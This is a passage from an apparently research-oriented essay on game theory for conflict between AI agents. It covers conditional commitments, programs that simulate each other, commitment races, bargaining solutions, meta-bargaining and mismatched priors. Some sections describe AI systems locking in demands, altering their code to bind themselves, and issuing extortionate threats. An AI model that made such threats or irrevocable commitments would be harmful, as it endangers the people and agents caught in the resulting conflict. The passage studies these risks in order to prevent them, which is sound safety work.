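Kalai and colleagues acknowledged that so many equilibria create a coordination problem. They compared it to an estate agent's office with a large stock of contracts, where a sale goes through only if the buyer and seller sign the same one. They thought ordinary conversation would probably be enough to coordinate, as it is for most house buyers. But choosing a contract is a bargaining problem much like the demand game, because if A signs the contract that gives A 8 and B signs the one that gives B 8, they fight.

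The set of possible outcomes depends on which devices are available. Kalai and colleagues suggested that it might be desirable to offer only devices that lead to efficient or fair results. Xiong proved in *Commitment Design* (2018) that some commitment protocol can always achieve Pareto efficiency. But somebody would have to design such a protocol and persuade the players to use it, and efficiency alone would not determine who gets 8 and who gets 2.

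### Private information

Fearon's other main explanation for war was private information. *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (Forges 2013) extends the theorem on conditional commitments to players with private information, such as the strength of their armies. The equilibrium payoffs are exactly the feasible ones that satisfy two conditions. First, each player, knowing its own information, must expect a payoff at least as high as the lowest the others could hold it to. Second, no player can gain by lying about its information, a condition economists call *incentive compatibility*. In some bargaining problems, no efficient outcome meets the second condition, because a deal that rewards strength tempts weak states to claim that they are strong.

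In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) considered agents that can also commit to reveal their secrets under chosen conditions. They assumed disclosure is verifiable, so an agent can hide a secret but cannot fake one. In their example, country 1 offers country 2 a share of a disputed territory without knowing whether country 2's army is strong. Inspectors could find out, but they would also discover a weak point that country 1 could attack, so a strong country 2 may keep them out. If country 1 thinks country 2 is probably weak, it makes a low offer, and a strong country 2 goes to war.

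A conditional device would let country 2 admit the inspectors only if country 1 had bound itself to make a suitable offer and leave the weak point alone. The general proof works similarly. If all the devices match, the players reveal their secrets to one another and carry out the agreed plan. If one player submits a different device, the others share what they know only among themselves and punish that player.

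This removes the condition of incentive compatibility, because the plan takes effect only after each player has disclosed the truth. Any feasible payoffs can then occur in equilibrium if each player, whatever its secret, gets at least the payoff the others could hold it to. These include fully efficient payoffs that Forges's theorem rules out, so private information need not cause war between agents with these abilities. But inefficient outcomes can still occur in equilibrium too, so the agents will not necessarily choose an efficient one. DiGiovanni and Clifton noted that agents would still have to coordinate on a plan when several are efficient and arguably fair.

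They also said that no human institution or AI system of the time could satisfy their assumptions. An agent would have to prove that the code it shows is the code that governs its behaviour, and showing the code might reveal the secret. They suggested that agents could put copies of themselves in a sealed box, where the copies would read each other's code and report only what both sides' commitments allowed. Developers working separately might still build systems that could not interpret each other's commitments.

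### Programs that simulate each other

Cooperation that depends on exact copying is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one of two identical programs makes the other defect against it, even though the comment doesn't change how the program behaves. Two developers could implement the same idea in slightly different code, and their programs would defect against each other.

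One alternative is a program that cooperates if it can find a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues recount that two such programs do cooperate if they can search for long enough proofs, even though their dependence on each other seems circular. This method is hard to use against a large neural network, because there may be no practical way to prove anything about what it will do. For that reason, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, studied programs that run the others to determine what they do.

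Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, devised a program of this kind for two players. With a small probability, say 5 per cent, it cooperates immediately. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move. When two of these programs meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually one cooperates immediately. Every simulation above it copies that move, so both programs cooperate. A program that always defects gets 5 in the 5 per cent of cases where its opponent cooperates immediately and 1 in the rest, for an average of 1.2, compared with the 3 it could get by cooperating. The programs don't need to be written the same way, because each responds only to the other's behaviour.

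With three players, a program that simulated both of the others could start a branching series of simulations that never ends. Cooper and colleagues solved this by having each program draw a random depth and simulate the others only at smaller depths. If all the programs read the same sequence of random numbers, they can support any feasible payoffs that give every player more than its minimax payoff. If each program has only private random numbers, they cannot even support every outcome in Tennenholtz's theorem.

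Cooper and colleagues proved this with an example about three pirates who have 30 gold pieces. If they all cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate can instead try to steal 14. At most two can succeed, with priority set by a fixed order, and everyone else then gets nothing. A pirate can also hire a lawyer. If two do, everyone gets 9 whatever the third does, but a single lawyer cannot stop a thief. Exact-copy programs can sustain the outcome in which each pirate gets 10, because a pirate who submits any other program faces two lawyers and gets 9.

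Simulation with private random numbers cannot support it, because a program can behave well at small depths and steal at greater ones. Suppose pirate 1 steals only at depth *t* or more, where *t* is the greatest depth that pirate 1's program reaches at least three quarters of the time. The other programs can detect this only at depth *t* + 1 or more, and both must detect it for the lawyers to work. (Stealing in return is too weak a punishment, because pirate 1 comes first in the order.) For the lawyers to deter pirate 1, pirate 2's program must therefore reach depth *t* + 1 at least three quarters of the time. But then pirate 2 could steal at that depth, and to deter this, pirate 1's program would have to reach depth *t* + 2 at least three quarters of the time, which contradicts the definition of *t*.

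Making programs more robust can therefore shrink the set of outcomes, but in this case it removes the only efficient outcome that treats the pirates equally. The restriction is also easy to escape, because agents able to run one another's code could probably find a common source of random numbers, which restores the full range of outcomes. Cooper and colleagues found that even without one, the restriction disappears in games where each player's action adds a separate amount to everyone's payoff. Nobody has worked out exactly which outcomes simulation can support in other games.

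### Racing to commit

An agent could also bind itself unconditionally. A 2026 research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems, gives an example. Two AIs dispute a resource, and each can lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of it. Because neither AI can verify the other's commitment immediately, both may lock in this demand before either learns that the other has done the same.

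This is the demand game with no way to revise a demand. As before, the two sides can make incompatible demands by chance or because each wrongly expects the other to make a modest one.

Agents might take this risk because a visible commitment can be very profitable. If B sees that A has irrevocably demanded 99 per cent, B does best to take the remaining 1 per cent. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) compared this to Chicken, in which the first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins. Each agent wants to commit before the other, which leads to a *commitment race*. The winner is the agent whose commitment the other learns about before making its own, regardless of which commitment was made earlier in time.

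Commitments would make the outcome easier to predict if everyone knew which agent would commit first, because that agent would take nearly everything. When the order is unknown, either agent might commit first, or both might commit too early and make incompatible demands.

Kokotajlo worried mainly that a race rewards agents for committing before they have thought carefully. In one of his examples, two AI systems commit early to punishing anyone who bullies them. Each counts a demand as bullying if it exceeds the share given by a formula for fair division, but they use different formulas. When they meet years later, their commitments force them into all-out war. He did not claim that such disasters were the most likely result.

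To reduce the risk of a clash, an agent could demand 60 per cent but promise to back down if the other side had made an incompatible demand. The Center on Long-Term Risk pointed out that the other agent could exploit this promise by demanding more. Suppose each agent makes either a firm or a soft demand for 60 per cent, and two soft agents would settle on 50 per cent each. A firm agent gets 60 per cent against a soft one, leaving it 40, and two firm agents get nothing. This is another game of Chicken. It has an equilibrium in which A is firm and B is soft, another with the roles reversed, and a third in which each is firm with probability 1/5, so they clash one time in 25.

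### Waiting, verifying and setting conditions

Advanced agents might foresee these problems and avoid rushing to commit. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), a blog post, argues that they need not hurry, because an agent can avoid looking at the other's commitment until it has finished thinking about its own. If both do this, neither can pressure the other, and each has a reason to pick a demand that is likely to be compatible with the other's. The post also proposes that agents respond to a clash by destroying part of each other's share, in proportion to how far the demands overlap. If both demand 51 per cent, each ends up with 47. Two demands for 60 per cent would leave each with 20, so the rule keeps losses small only when the misjudgement is small.

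An update to the post describes a possibly fatal flaw. An agent might do better to yield to opponents that committed without knowing it would yield, since its willingness to yield could not have encouraged them. But if agents make that exception, committing blindly is advantageous after all. Kokotajlo had also expected agents to see the value of waiting, but he worried that each would weigh it against its own advantage from moving first, and so commit earlier than would be best for them all.

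Another objection is that people rarely lock themselves into threats or costly fights. Kokotajlo replied that an AI system could bind itself by altering its code, and that others might find its threats easier to believe. It might also care less about its reputation if it did not expect to meet many other powerful agents. These are reasons to doubt that human experience is a reliable guide, but they don't show how often such agents would make threats.

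Faster verification would prevent the clash in the 60 per cent example, which depends on a delay. An agent that saw at once that its rival had locked in 60 per cent could settle for 40. But the sooner others can see a commitment, the more an agent gains by making one first. If nobody could ever see commitments, racing to commit would be pointless, because a hidden commitment cannot make anyone yield. The danger of a clash is therefore greatest when agents expect others to see their commitments eventually but cannot check their rivals' commitments before making their own.

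Agents could instead commit conditionally, as in the models of Tennenholtz and of Kalai and colleagues, or adopt safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave every party at least as well off whatever their original strategies were. Conditional commitments work well when both agents choose the same plan, but if their plans differ, both receive the punishment meant to deter deviation. Suppose A's device demands 50 if B has signed the same contract and 100 otherwise, while B's device demands 55 under a matching contract and 100 otherwise. Both then demand 100 and get nothing, although they were only 5 units apart. A milder fallback would reduce the loss from a mismatch, but it would also give the other side less reason to accept the plan, which is the same weakness that makes a promise to back down easy to exploit.

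## Rules proposed for choosing one equilibrium

Agents could avoid incompatible commitments if they shared a rule for choosing one equilibrium. Game theorists have proposed many such rules. Some rank equilibria by their payoffs, and others start from principles of fair or rational division. A third approach adds detail to the game, such as a timetable for offers, until only one equilibrium remains.

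### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

In Stag Hunt, two hunters each choose between a stag, which they can catch only together, and a hare, which either can catch alone. In the version Bokrantz uses, each gets 4 if both hunt the stag and 2 if both hunt hares. If they choose differently, the one who hunts hares gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Both hunting the stag and both hunting hares are equilibria.

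Harsanyi and Selten (1988) compared equilibria like these in two ways. One equilibrium *payoff-dominates* another if every player gets more in it, which favours the stag. *Risk dominance* depends on how much each player would lose by switching strategy while the other does not. A hunter loses 1 by abandoning the stag while the other still hunts it, and 2 by abandoning hares while the other still hunts them. With two players and two strategies each, the risk-dominant equilibrium has the larger product of the two players' losses. That product is 4 for hares and 1 for the stag, so hunting hares is risk-dominant. A hunter who has no idea what the other will do, and so gives each choice a probability of one half, expects 2 from the stag and 2.5 from hares.

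Harsanyi and Selten gave payoff dominance priority over risk dominance, though Harsanyi later dropped payoff dominance from the theory. Even when the two criteria agree, players may ignore both. *Why Do Experimental Subjects Choose an Equilibrium which Is Neither Payoff Nor Risk Dominant?* describes an experiment in which only half of the subjects chose the strategy that both criteria favoured.

Payoff dominance cannot choose among efficient divisions of a fixed prize, because none gives both players more than another does. Risk dominance can choose between two of them by comparing what each player would lose by switching alone to the other division. It multiplies the two players' losses at each division and selects the division with the larger product. Suppose the players of the demand game consider only two divisions of the 100 units, 70 for A and 30 for B, or 50 each. At 70 and 30, A would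 lose 20 by asking for 50, while B would lose all 30 by asking for 50, because the demands would clash. The product is 600. At 50 each, A would lose 50 by asking for 70 and B would lose 20 by asking for 30. The product is 1,000, so risk dominance selects the equal division. In any such comparison, the selected division also has the larger product of the players' payoffs, here 2,500 against 2,100.

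### Bargaining solutions

A *bargaining solution* selects an outcome for every bargaining problem, given the payoffs the players could reach together and their disagreement point. The best-known one, the *Nash solution*, maximises the product of the players' gains over the disagreement point. Nash showed that it is the only solution that satisfies four axioms. The outcome must be efficient, must treat players in identical positions identically, and must not depend on the units used to measure each player's utility (*scale invariance*). Removing options that the solution did not select must also leave the selection unchanged (*independence of irrelevant alternatives*).

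The last axiom, independence, can leave a player worse off when new options improve what that player could get. Suppose each of two players can get at most 1, and a compromise gives them 0.75 each. The Nash solution selects the compromise. Now add an option that gives player 1 a payoff of 1 and player 2 a payoff of 0.7. If the players can also randomise, player 2 can now get at least as much as before for every payoff player 1 might receive. Yet the Nash solution selects the new option, which cuts player 2's payoff from 0.75 to 0.7. The *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* replaces independence with *monotonicity*, which rules out such losses when the other player's best possible payoff hasn't changed. This solution gives both players the same fraction of the most they could each get, so player 2's payoff rises to about 0.77.

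Two other solutions compare the players' utilities, so they are not scale invariant. The *egalitarian solution* gives both players equal gains, and adding options never leaves either player worse off. The *utilitarian solution* maximises the sum of the players' utilities.

Suppose the players divide a prize of size 1. If player 1 gets a share *x*, player 1's utility is *x* and player 2's is 2√(1 − *x*), so each extra slice is worth less to player 2 the more player 2 already has. If they disagree, both get zero. The table shows player 1's share under each solution, both with these utilities and with player 2's utility halved to √(1 − *x*), which changes only the scale. One of the solutions, the *relative utilitarian* solution, rescales the utilities so that each player's best possible gain is 1 before adding them.

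| Solution | What it requires | Player 1's share | Share with player 2's units halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | Largest product of gains | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Equal fractions of the best possible gains | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Egalitarian | Equal gains | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Utilitarian | Largest sum of utilities | 0 | 0.75 |
| Relative utilitarian | Largest sum of rescaled utilities | 0.75 | 0.75 |

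The utilitarian solution gives player 1 nothing because, in the original units, player 2 always gains at least as much from an extra slice as player 1 does. This division depends entirely on how the two players' scales compare. People have some sense of how one person's loss compares with another's, but agents built separately for different purposes might have no common unit for comparing their gains and losses.

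Even solutions that avoid this problem can lead to incompatible demands. The Nash solution gives player 1 about 0.67 of the prize and player 2 about 0.33, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives them about 0.62 and 0.38. If each player insists on the solution that favours them, their demands total about 1.05 and both get nothing. They would reach a deal if each adopted the solution that favours the other, because their demands would total about 0.95, though about 0.05 of the prize would go unclaimed.

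Nash also offered a reason for selfish players to arrive at the Nash solution. Suppose the players of the demand game are slightly unsure how large the prize is, so a small cut in either player's demand makes it a little less likely that their demands exceed the prize. By cutting its demand by 1 unit, a player who has asked for 70 gives up a seventieth of what it stands to gain, while a player who has asked for 30 gives up a thirtieth, so the first player has more reason to cut. Their incentives balance only at the Nash solution, where a small concession would take the same fraction of each player's g
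ain. As the uncertainty shrinks, only this one of the demand game's many equilibria remains. This uniqueness requires the uncertainty to be about the size of the prize, common to both players, and smooth enough that every small concession helps.

### Offers and counteroffers

Rubinstein (1982) obtained a unique division without any uncertainty about the prize. Two players take turns proposing how to divide it until one accepts the other's offer. Each refusal delays agreement by a round, and both players have the same discount factor *δ*.

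Suppose whoever makes an offer can expect a share *v*. The other player can refuse, make the next offer and expect *v* one round later, which is worth *δv* now. The proposer therefore offers *δv* and keeps 1 − *δv*. Since 1 − *δv* must equal *v*, the proposer gets 1/(1 + *δ*). Rubinstein proved that this is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium outcome. Unlike in the demand game, a player can't credibly hold out for 99 per cent, because it would rather accept slightly less today than wait another round for the full 99 per cent.

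With a discount factor of 0.9, the first proposer gets about 53 per cent. If the players make offers in rapid succession, *δ* approaches 1 and the division approaches equality or, in the worked example, the Nash share of 0.67. If the players are not equally patient and both value the prize in proportion to its size, the ratio of their shares approaches the inverse of the ratio of their discount rates. A player who discounts at 5 per cent a year gets twice as much as one who discounts at 10 per cent.

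Rubinstein's model has a unique outcome because it fixes the timetable and assumes that each player knows how much the other loses by waiting. If player 1 could always make two offers for each one that player 2 makes, player 1 would get nearly two thirds of the prize instead of half, however rapid the offers. In Miettinen and Perea's *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* (2015), both players can visibly commit to a share before each round, at a small cost that rises with the share. As that cost approaches zero and the number of possible rounds grows, the unique outcome becomes the reverse of Rubinstein's, with the second mover getting 1/(1 + *δ*). This makes little difference to patient players, who get nearly equal shares either way, but agents that could commit would presumably also try to change the timetable.

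There can again be many equilibria if the players affect each other's payoffs while they negotiate, as two countries do through their tariffs before they sign a trade treaty. Busch and Wen (1995), in *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, found that only some negotiations of this kind have a unique equilibrium. Miller and Watson (2023), in *An Active-Contracting Perspective on Equilibrium Selection in Relational Contracts*, examined long relationships in which the parties bargain repeatedly. They concluded that the features modellers had used to represent bargaining power do not change the set of equilibrium payoffs, so the analyst chooses the outcome arbitrarily. Their own theory gives sharp predictions, but it relies on added axioms about how the parties interpret what they have negotiated.

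### A reputation for obstinacy

*Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) takes a different approach, assuming that each player has a small chance of being an obstinate type, who demands a fixed share and never accepts less. A rational player can pretend to be obstinate by making the same demand. If the two players' demands are incompatible, each waits for the other to give in.

While they wait, each player gives in at a rate that leaves the other just willing to keep waiting. The longer a player holds out, the more likely it is to be obstinate. In equilibrium, both players must become certain of each other's obstinacy at the same moment, because a rational player gives in at once to an opponent it knows to be obstinate. A player whose reputation would otherwise grow too slowly sometimes gives in at the start, so that if it doesn't give in at that point, its reputation rises enough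 to catch up.

This penalises greed. Suppose A demands 60 of 100 units and B demands 50, the two are equally impatient, and each has a 1 per cent chance of being obstinate. B would get only 40 by giving in, while A would get 50, so B has less to lose by waiting. A therefore needs to concede only slowly to keep B willing to wait, so A's reputation for obstinacy grows more slowly than B's. To catch up, A must give in immediately about 60 per cent of the time. If the chance of obstinacy falls to one in a million, that figure rises to about 94 per cent.

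As the chance that a player is obstinate approaches zero, delay disappears. If the players can imitate a wide enough range of obstinate types, they divide the prize in inverse proportion to their rates of impatience, as in Rubinstein's model with rapid offers. This result is more robust than Rubinstein's because the timing of offers after the opening demands doesn't matter, provided both players can make offers frequently. People also behave broadly as it predicts. In an experiment reported in *Bargaining and reputation* (Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer, 2023), subjects imitated the obstinate types that the experimenters had introduced.

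Abreu and Gul objected that Rubinstein's outcome depends entirely on a "marginal" feature, the slight loss from waiting between offers, but they acknowledged that a similar objection applies to their own use of slight irrationality. The result also depends on which kind of irrationality is allowed. Fudenberg and Maskin had used small doubts about a player's rationality to support almost any outcome of a long repeated game. Abreu and Gul avoided this by considering only irrational types who never change their demands.

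Abreu and Pearce (2007), in *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*, allowed much more complicated types, who might punish, reward or change their demands over time. Two equally patient players repeat a game and can at any point sign a binding contract that governs the rest of it. Without obstinate types, almost any efficient division can occur in equilibrium. With a small chance of them, rational players' payoffs are close to those from *Nash bargaining with threats*, in which each player first chooses what it will do if they fail to agree. The Nash solution is then applied, using the payoffs from carrying out those threats as the disagreement point.

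The choice of threat can greatly affect the division. Suppose two players divide 100 units that both value in proportion to the amount, and A threatens an action that would make A lose 5 units and B lose 25. The Nash solution then gives A 60 and B 40, although A never carries out the threat. In *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, Abreu and Pearce (2015) later gave this solution another foundation, based on a suggestion that Nash made but did not pursue.

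The 2007 result depends on the assumption that each obstinate type announces its strategy truthfully at the start, so an opponent always knows which type a player is claiming to be. Wolitzky (2011), in *Indeterminacy of reputation effects in repeated games with contracts*, removed the announcement. In one example, two players repeat a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. The only obstinate type always defects, demands 1 and accepts nothing less. Each rational player then gets exactly 1, however unlikely that type is.

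Wolitzky then supposed that most obstinate types are soft, meaning that they behave like the tough type but may give in at any moment. A rational player facing an apparently tough opponent now has a reason to keep waiting, since the opponent may be soft. If nine in ten obstinate types are soft, the wait can last so long that pretending to be tough is worth only 0.1, and a rational player's equilibrium payoff can be anything between 0.1 and 1.9. Wolitzky proved that a similar change to the mix of types, with the same total chance of obstinacy, makes almost every efficient division possible in equilibrium again in such games. The prediction therefore depends not only on whether tough types exist but also on how common they are compared with other types that look the same.

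### Conventions in a population

Selection could also happen gradually across a population, without anyone reasoning about it. *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young 1993) models many players who take turns at a coordination game. Each player looks at a sample of past play and chooses the best reply to it, but occasionally makes a mistake. Without mistakes, the population can settle into any of several conventions and stay there. Rare mistakes sometimes tip it from one convention to another, but some are harder to leave than others, so in the long run the population typically spends almost all its time in just one, which economists call *stochastically stable*.

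In the Stag Hunt above, hunting the stag is worthwhile only if at least two thirds of the others do it. Suppose each player looks at ten past choices. If everyone has been hunting the stag, four mistakes in the sample are enough to make a player switch to hares, whereas a switch from everyone hunting hares to the stag takes seven. When 1 per cent of choices are mistakes, the switch to the stag is about a million times less likely than the switch to hares, so the population nearly always hunts hares. Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993) also found that rare mistakes favour the risk-dominant equilibrium in games of this size.

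This result depends on how players make mistakes. *Coalitional stochastic stability* recounts Bergin and Lipman's 1996 proof that, if mistakes can be more common in some situations than in others, a suitable choice of error rates can select any convention that would persist without mistakes. Ille, in *State-Dependent Stochastic Stability and the Non-Existence of Conventions*, considered the plausible case in which players make fewer mistakes when mistakes would reduce their payoffs more. The prediction stays the same in games with certain symmetries but may change in others.

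The population may also take an extremely long time to move between conventions, as Ellison showed in 1993, though later work found that it can move faster through a series of small steps. Machines could play many more rounds than people, but they might also make fewer mistakes. If the error rate in the Stag Hunt fell from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent, four mistakes in a sample would become a hundred million times rarer. In practice, the convention would then depend on where the population started. The process does not apply to two powerful agents that meet only once, because it requires a population that interacts over a long period.

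### Bargaining over the rule

If the agents cannot rely on a procedure or a shared history, they might try to agree on a bargaining solution. Torges described this choice as a further bargaining problem. In the worked example, player 1 does better under the Nash solution and player 2 does better under Kalai–Smorodinsky. A second rule for choosing between the solutions would also favour one player, so the agents would have to bargain over that rule too, and so on without end.

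An agent could settle on one equilibrium by accepting any efficient agreement its counterpart proposes. Torges objects that others could easily exploit such an agent, so developers would have little reason to build one. Agents may also be unable to reconsider, because their training or an earlier race to commit has fixed the solution they favor.

Economists have studied a version of this regress under the name *meta-bargaining*, and found that it can end. In the model from *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal* (van Damme, 1986), each player proposes a bargaining solution. If the resulting demands are incompatible, neither player may receive more than it demanded, and both apply their solutions again to the remaining options. Among solutions that meet a few standard conditions, only the Nash solution is an equilibrium choice in every bargaining problem.

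In the worked example, player 1 uses the Nash solution and demands 0.67, while player 2 uses Kalai–Smorodinsky and demands 0.38. The procedure then removes every option that gives player 1 more than 0.67 or player 2 more than 0.38. Player 1's demand stays at 0.67, because removing options the Nash solution did not select does not change its result. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution depends on the most each player could get from the remaining options, and that maximum has fallen further for player 2. Player 2's demand therefore falls to 0.36, then to 0.34, and eventually to the Nash share of 0.33, so player 2 gains nothing by using Kalai–Smorodinsky. But removing options one after another suits the Nash solution, which assumes the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

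Other procedures favour other solutions. *Mechanisms supporting the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* (2003) improves on Chun's version of van Damme's procedure, under which only the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution has this property. Naeve-Steinweg (1997), in *A non-cooperative approach to meta-bargaining theory*, changed the procedure again so that only the egalitarian solution has the property. Trockel (2002), in *A universal meta bargaining implementation of the Nash solution*, let any number of players propose any solution, and the result again favoured the Nash solution. Even one procedure can lead to different solutions depending on its details. In *Revising Claims and Resisting Ultimatums in Bargaining Problems* (Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn, 2014), players reach the Nash solution if they can never revise their claims and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution if they always can.

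The regress therefore stops once the agents share a procedure, but they still need some way to agree on that procedure. This supports Torges's claim that bargaining alone cannot produce the first shared rule. The agents might still share one for other reasons, such as similar training. Even if they do not, they will not necessarily fight over the difference. In the worked example, the two solutions differ by only a twentieth of the prize, and a player who has not yet committed would much rather accept the less favourable one than get nothing. But the same is true of the other player, so each has some reason to wait for the other to give way.

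### Whether reflection would settle the axioms

A natural reply to the regress is that highly capable agents would stop asking which solution benefits them and work out which axioms are best. The Nash solution is the strongest candidate for what they would choose. Models with uncertainty about the prize, rapid offers (as in Rubinstein's model) or obstinate opponents all lead to it, as do two of the meta-bargaining procedures, at least when the players are equally patient. An agent might see this as evidence that the Nash solution isn't just one of many possible conventions.

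But the first three of these routes rely on similar reasoning. In each, a player decides whether to concede by comparing what it would give up with what it would lose through a clash or a delay, and the Nash solution is where those pressures balance. The agreement among these routes is good evidence that players under such pressures would divide a prize that way, but weaker evidence that agents free to choose their principles would accept the result. An impatient agent might object to losing half its share because of its impatience, and an agent facing a cruel threat that is easy to carry out might refuse to let the threat count.

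Peitler (2023), in *Rational Bargaining*, also disputes the axioms themselves, arguing that neither the Nash nor the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is rational. If an arbitrator must give an indivisible object to one of two people with equal claims, both solutions recommend tossing a coin. But under the standard theory of rational choice, the value of a coin toss is the average of the values of its two outcomes, so an arbitrator cannot prefer the toss to both of them. Peitler therefore requires that any option that is best without randomisation remain among the best when randomisation is allowed. Together with several more familiar axioms, this leads to the relative utilitarian solution, which gives player 1 a share of 0.75 in the worked example.

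Many people would say that the coin toss is fairer, and that a theory of rational choice that cannot explain this is incomplete. Peitler replies that the toss appeals to people for other reasons. They may value taking part in a fair public procedure, a toss is an obvious way to break a tie, and it protects against a biased arbitrator. None of these reasons would justify a secret toss by an arbitrator known to be impartial.

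That is a reasonable defence of how an arbitrator should choose, but it is less persuasive for two agents with no arbitrator above them. Both can be rational and still disagree about what to do together, and the theory of individual choice doesn't require the pair to behave like a single rational agent. Peitler's central axiom also doesn't restrict the choice in problems like the worked example, where randomising adds no new possibilities. Peitler's axioms are also incompatible with the full independence of irrelevant alternatives. An agent that finds both sets of principles attractive has to give up at least one principle, and two careful agents could give up different ones.

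Reflection could still narrow the disagreement. Agents with no common unit of utility have good reason to reject the ordinary egalitarian and utilitarian solutions, whose results in the worked example range from 0 to 0.83 depending on the units. The three solutions in the table that do not depend on units give player 1 between 0.62 and 0.75. Agents that can still adjust their demands could probably settle a dispute of that size, especially if a clash would be ruinous. But even a small difference is dangerous for agents that must commit before they can compare conclusions, and each has to guess which solution the other has adopted.

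## Prior beliefs and beliefs about beliefs

To guess which bargaining solution its counterpart has adopted, an agent needs beliefs about the counterpart, including what the counterpart expects the agent to do. Game theorists usually assume that all these beliefs derive from a shared prior. Without that assumption, two agents can both reason correctly and still reach a disastrous outcome. Other results show that tiny changes in what players believe about one another's beliefs can determine which outcome is rational.

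### Types and the common prior

In the late 1960s, John Harsanyi showed how to model games in which players have private information. Each player has a *type*, which represents everything it privately knows, such as the strength of its army or whether it is bluffing. A player's type also determines the probabilities it assigns to the other players' types. In a *Bayesian Nash equilibrium*, no player of any type can expect to do better by changing its strategy, given those probabilities and the other players' strategies.

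Suppose A can make one final offer to B for a territory worth 1. B's army may be weak or strong, and only B knows which. War is worth 0.7 to A and 0.1 to B if B is weak, and 0.4 to each if B is strong. If A offers 0.4, either type of B accepts and A keeps 0.6. If A offers 0.1, a weak B accepts and A keeps 0.9, but a strong B fights and A gets 0.4. When A thinks the two types are equally likely, the low offer yields 0.65 on average, so A makes the low offer and a strong B goes to war. If A thought the probability that B was strong was above 0.6, A would make the high offer and there would be no war.

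The outcome here depends on A's prior alone, because B sees the offer before responding. In most games, each player also has to predict what the others believe. Modellers usually assume a common prior, which lets each player work out what every type of every other player believes.

Clifton's *prior selection problem* is that AI systems built by different developers are not guaranteed to share a prior. Many priors may be reasonable, and a system's "beliefs" may be a complicated property of a neural network.

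### A threat that nobody wanted to carry out

Clifton illustrated the danger with a threatener who demands resources from a target. Some threateners can bind themselves to carry out a threat if the target refuses, while others can only bluff. Suppose the target loses 10 by giving in and 100 if the threat is carried out. The target should give in only if it thinks the probability that the threat is real is above 0.1. A threatener loses nothing by bluffing, so the target cannot tell from the demand which kind of threatener it faces. Carrying out the threat is the worst outcome for both sides, so a threatener binds itself only if it expects the target to give in.

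Suppose this threatener can bind itself, and assumes that both sides start from a probability of 0.3 that it can. It reasons that the target expects to lose 30 by refusing and will therefore pay 10, so it makes the threat and binds itself. But the target's estimate is 0.05, so the target expects to lose only 5 by refusing. It refuses, and the threatener carries out the threat. This would not have happened if they had shared either estimate, because the target would have paid at 0.3, and at 0.05 the threatener would have foreseen the refusal and made no threat.

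Disagreement leads to the disaster only if the threatener's estimate is above the 0.1 threshold and the target's is below it. Estimates of 0.3 and 0.15 lead to the same choices as a shared estimate would, because both are above 0.1. If the threatener's estimate were 0.05 and the target's were 0.3, the threatener would only miss a chance to extort something.

The threatener knows whether it can commit, but it is wrong about what the target believes, so it has a false *higher-order belief*. Knowing that the target's estimate is 0.05 would correct this mistake, even if the two agents still disagreed.

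The agents could not solve the problem by reporting and averaging their estimates, because the target would gain by understating its own. Clifton suggested that developers could agree beforehand on a measure of how well an estimate fits the data both agents have observed. In high-stakes disputes, both agents would then adopt the estimate that fits best.

### Is this just a matter of not knowing one's partner?

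Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied to Clifton that choosing an equilibrium and choosing a prior are both problems of not knowing enough about the other player. Shah expected fairly good results if even one agent knew exactly whom it was dealing with. The threat model supports this, since a threatener that knew the target's estimate would not make the threat, and a target that knew the threatener could commit would give in.

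Clifton answered that developers can coordinate to make sure their agents do know their partners. Shah thought that developers who could coordinate so closely would do better to deploy a single agent. Michael Dennis, another AI researcher, disagreed because there may be good reasons to have many agents, such as avoiding a single point of failure. Developers might also be able to agree on a prior but not on what their agents should do in every situation.

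Shah also doubted that two agents could both have well-defined beliefs about each other. If A has a complete model of B, and B has a complete model of A, then A's model of B contains a model of A. Shah at first called this impossible and later "usually impossible". Dennis replied that game theorists avoid this problem by describing a set of possible worlds, each of which specifies the state of the world and what every agent has in memory. Each agent assigns probabilities to these worlds, and its beliefs about the others' beliefs follow from those probabilities. The agents need to agree on which worlds are possible, but not on how likely each one is.

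Dennis is right about the mathematics. Morris and Shin recount in *Global Games* (2000) that Mertens and Zamir showed in 1985 how to describe a player's type completely by an endless hierarchy of beliefs: beliefs about the payoffs, beliefs about the other players' beliefs about the payoffs, and so on. But Shah's practical worry remains. Much of this hierarchy simplifies when players share a prior, but when they don't, any level might affect what they should do, and knowing a partner would mean knowing every level.

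### How slight uncertainty can select an equilibrium

Higher-order beliefs can also remove equilibria. In a *global game*, the game is drawn at random from a range of possible games, and each player observes its payoffs with a small error. Carlsson and van Damme introduced the idea with an example in which two players decide whether to invest. Staying out yields 0. Investing yields *θ* if the other player also invests and *θ* − 1 if not. If both players know that *θ* is 0.4, this is a kind of Stag Hunt. In one equilibrium both invest and get 0.4, and in another both stay out.

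Now suppose that each player sees *θ* plus a separate random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, and has no other information about *θ*. A player whose signal is below 0 stays out, because investing would lose money on average even if the other player invested. If a player's signal is just above 0, the other player's signal is about as likely to be lower as higher, so there is nearly an even chance that the other stays out. Investing would lose about 0.5 on average, so a player with this signal stays out too.

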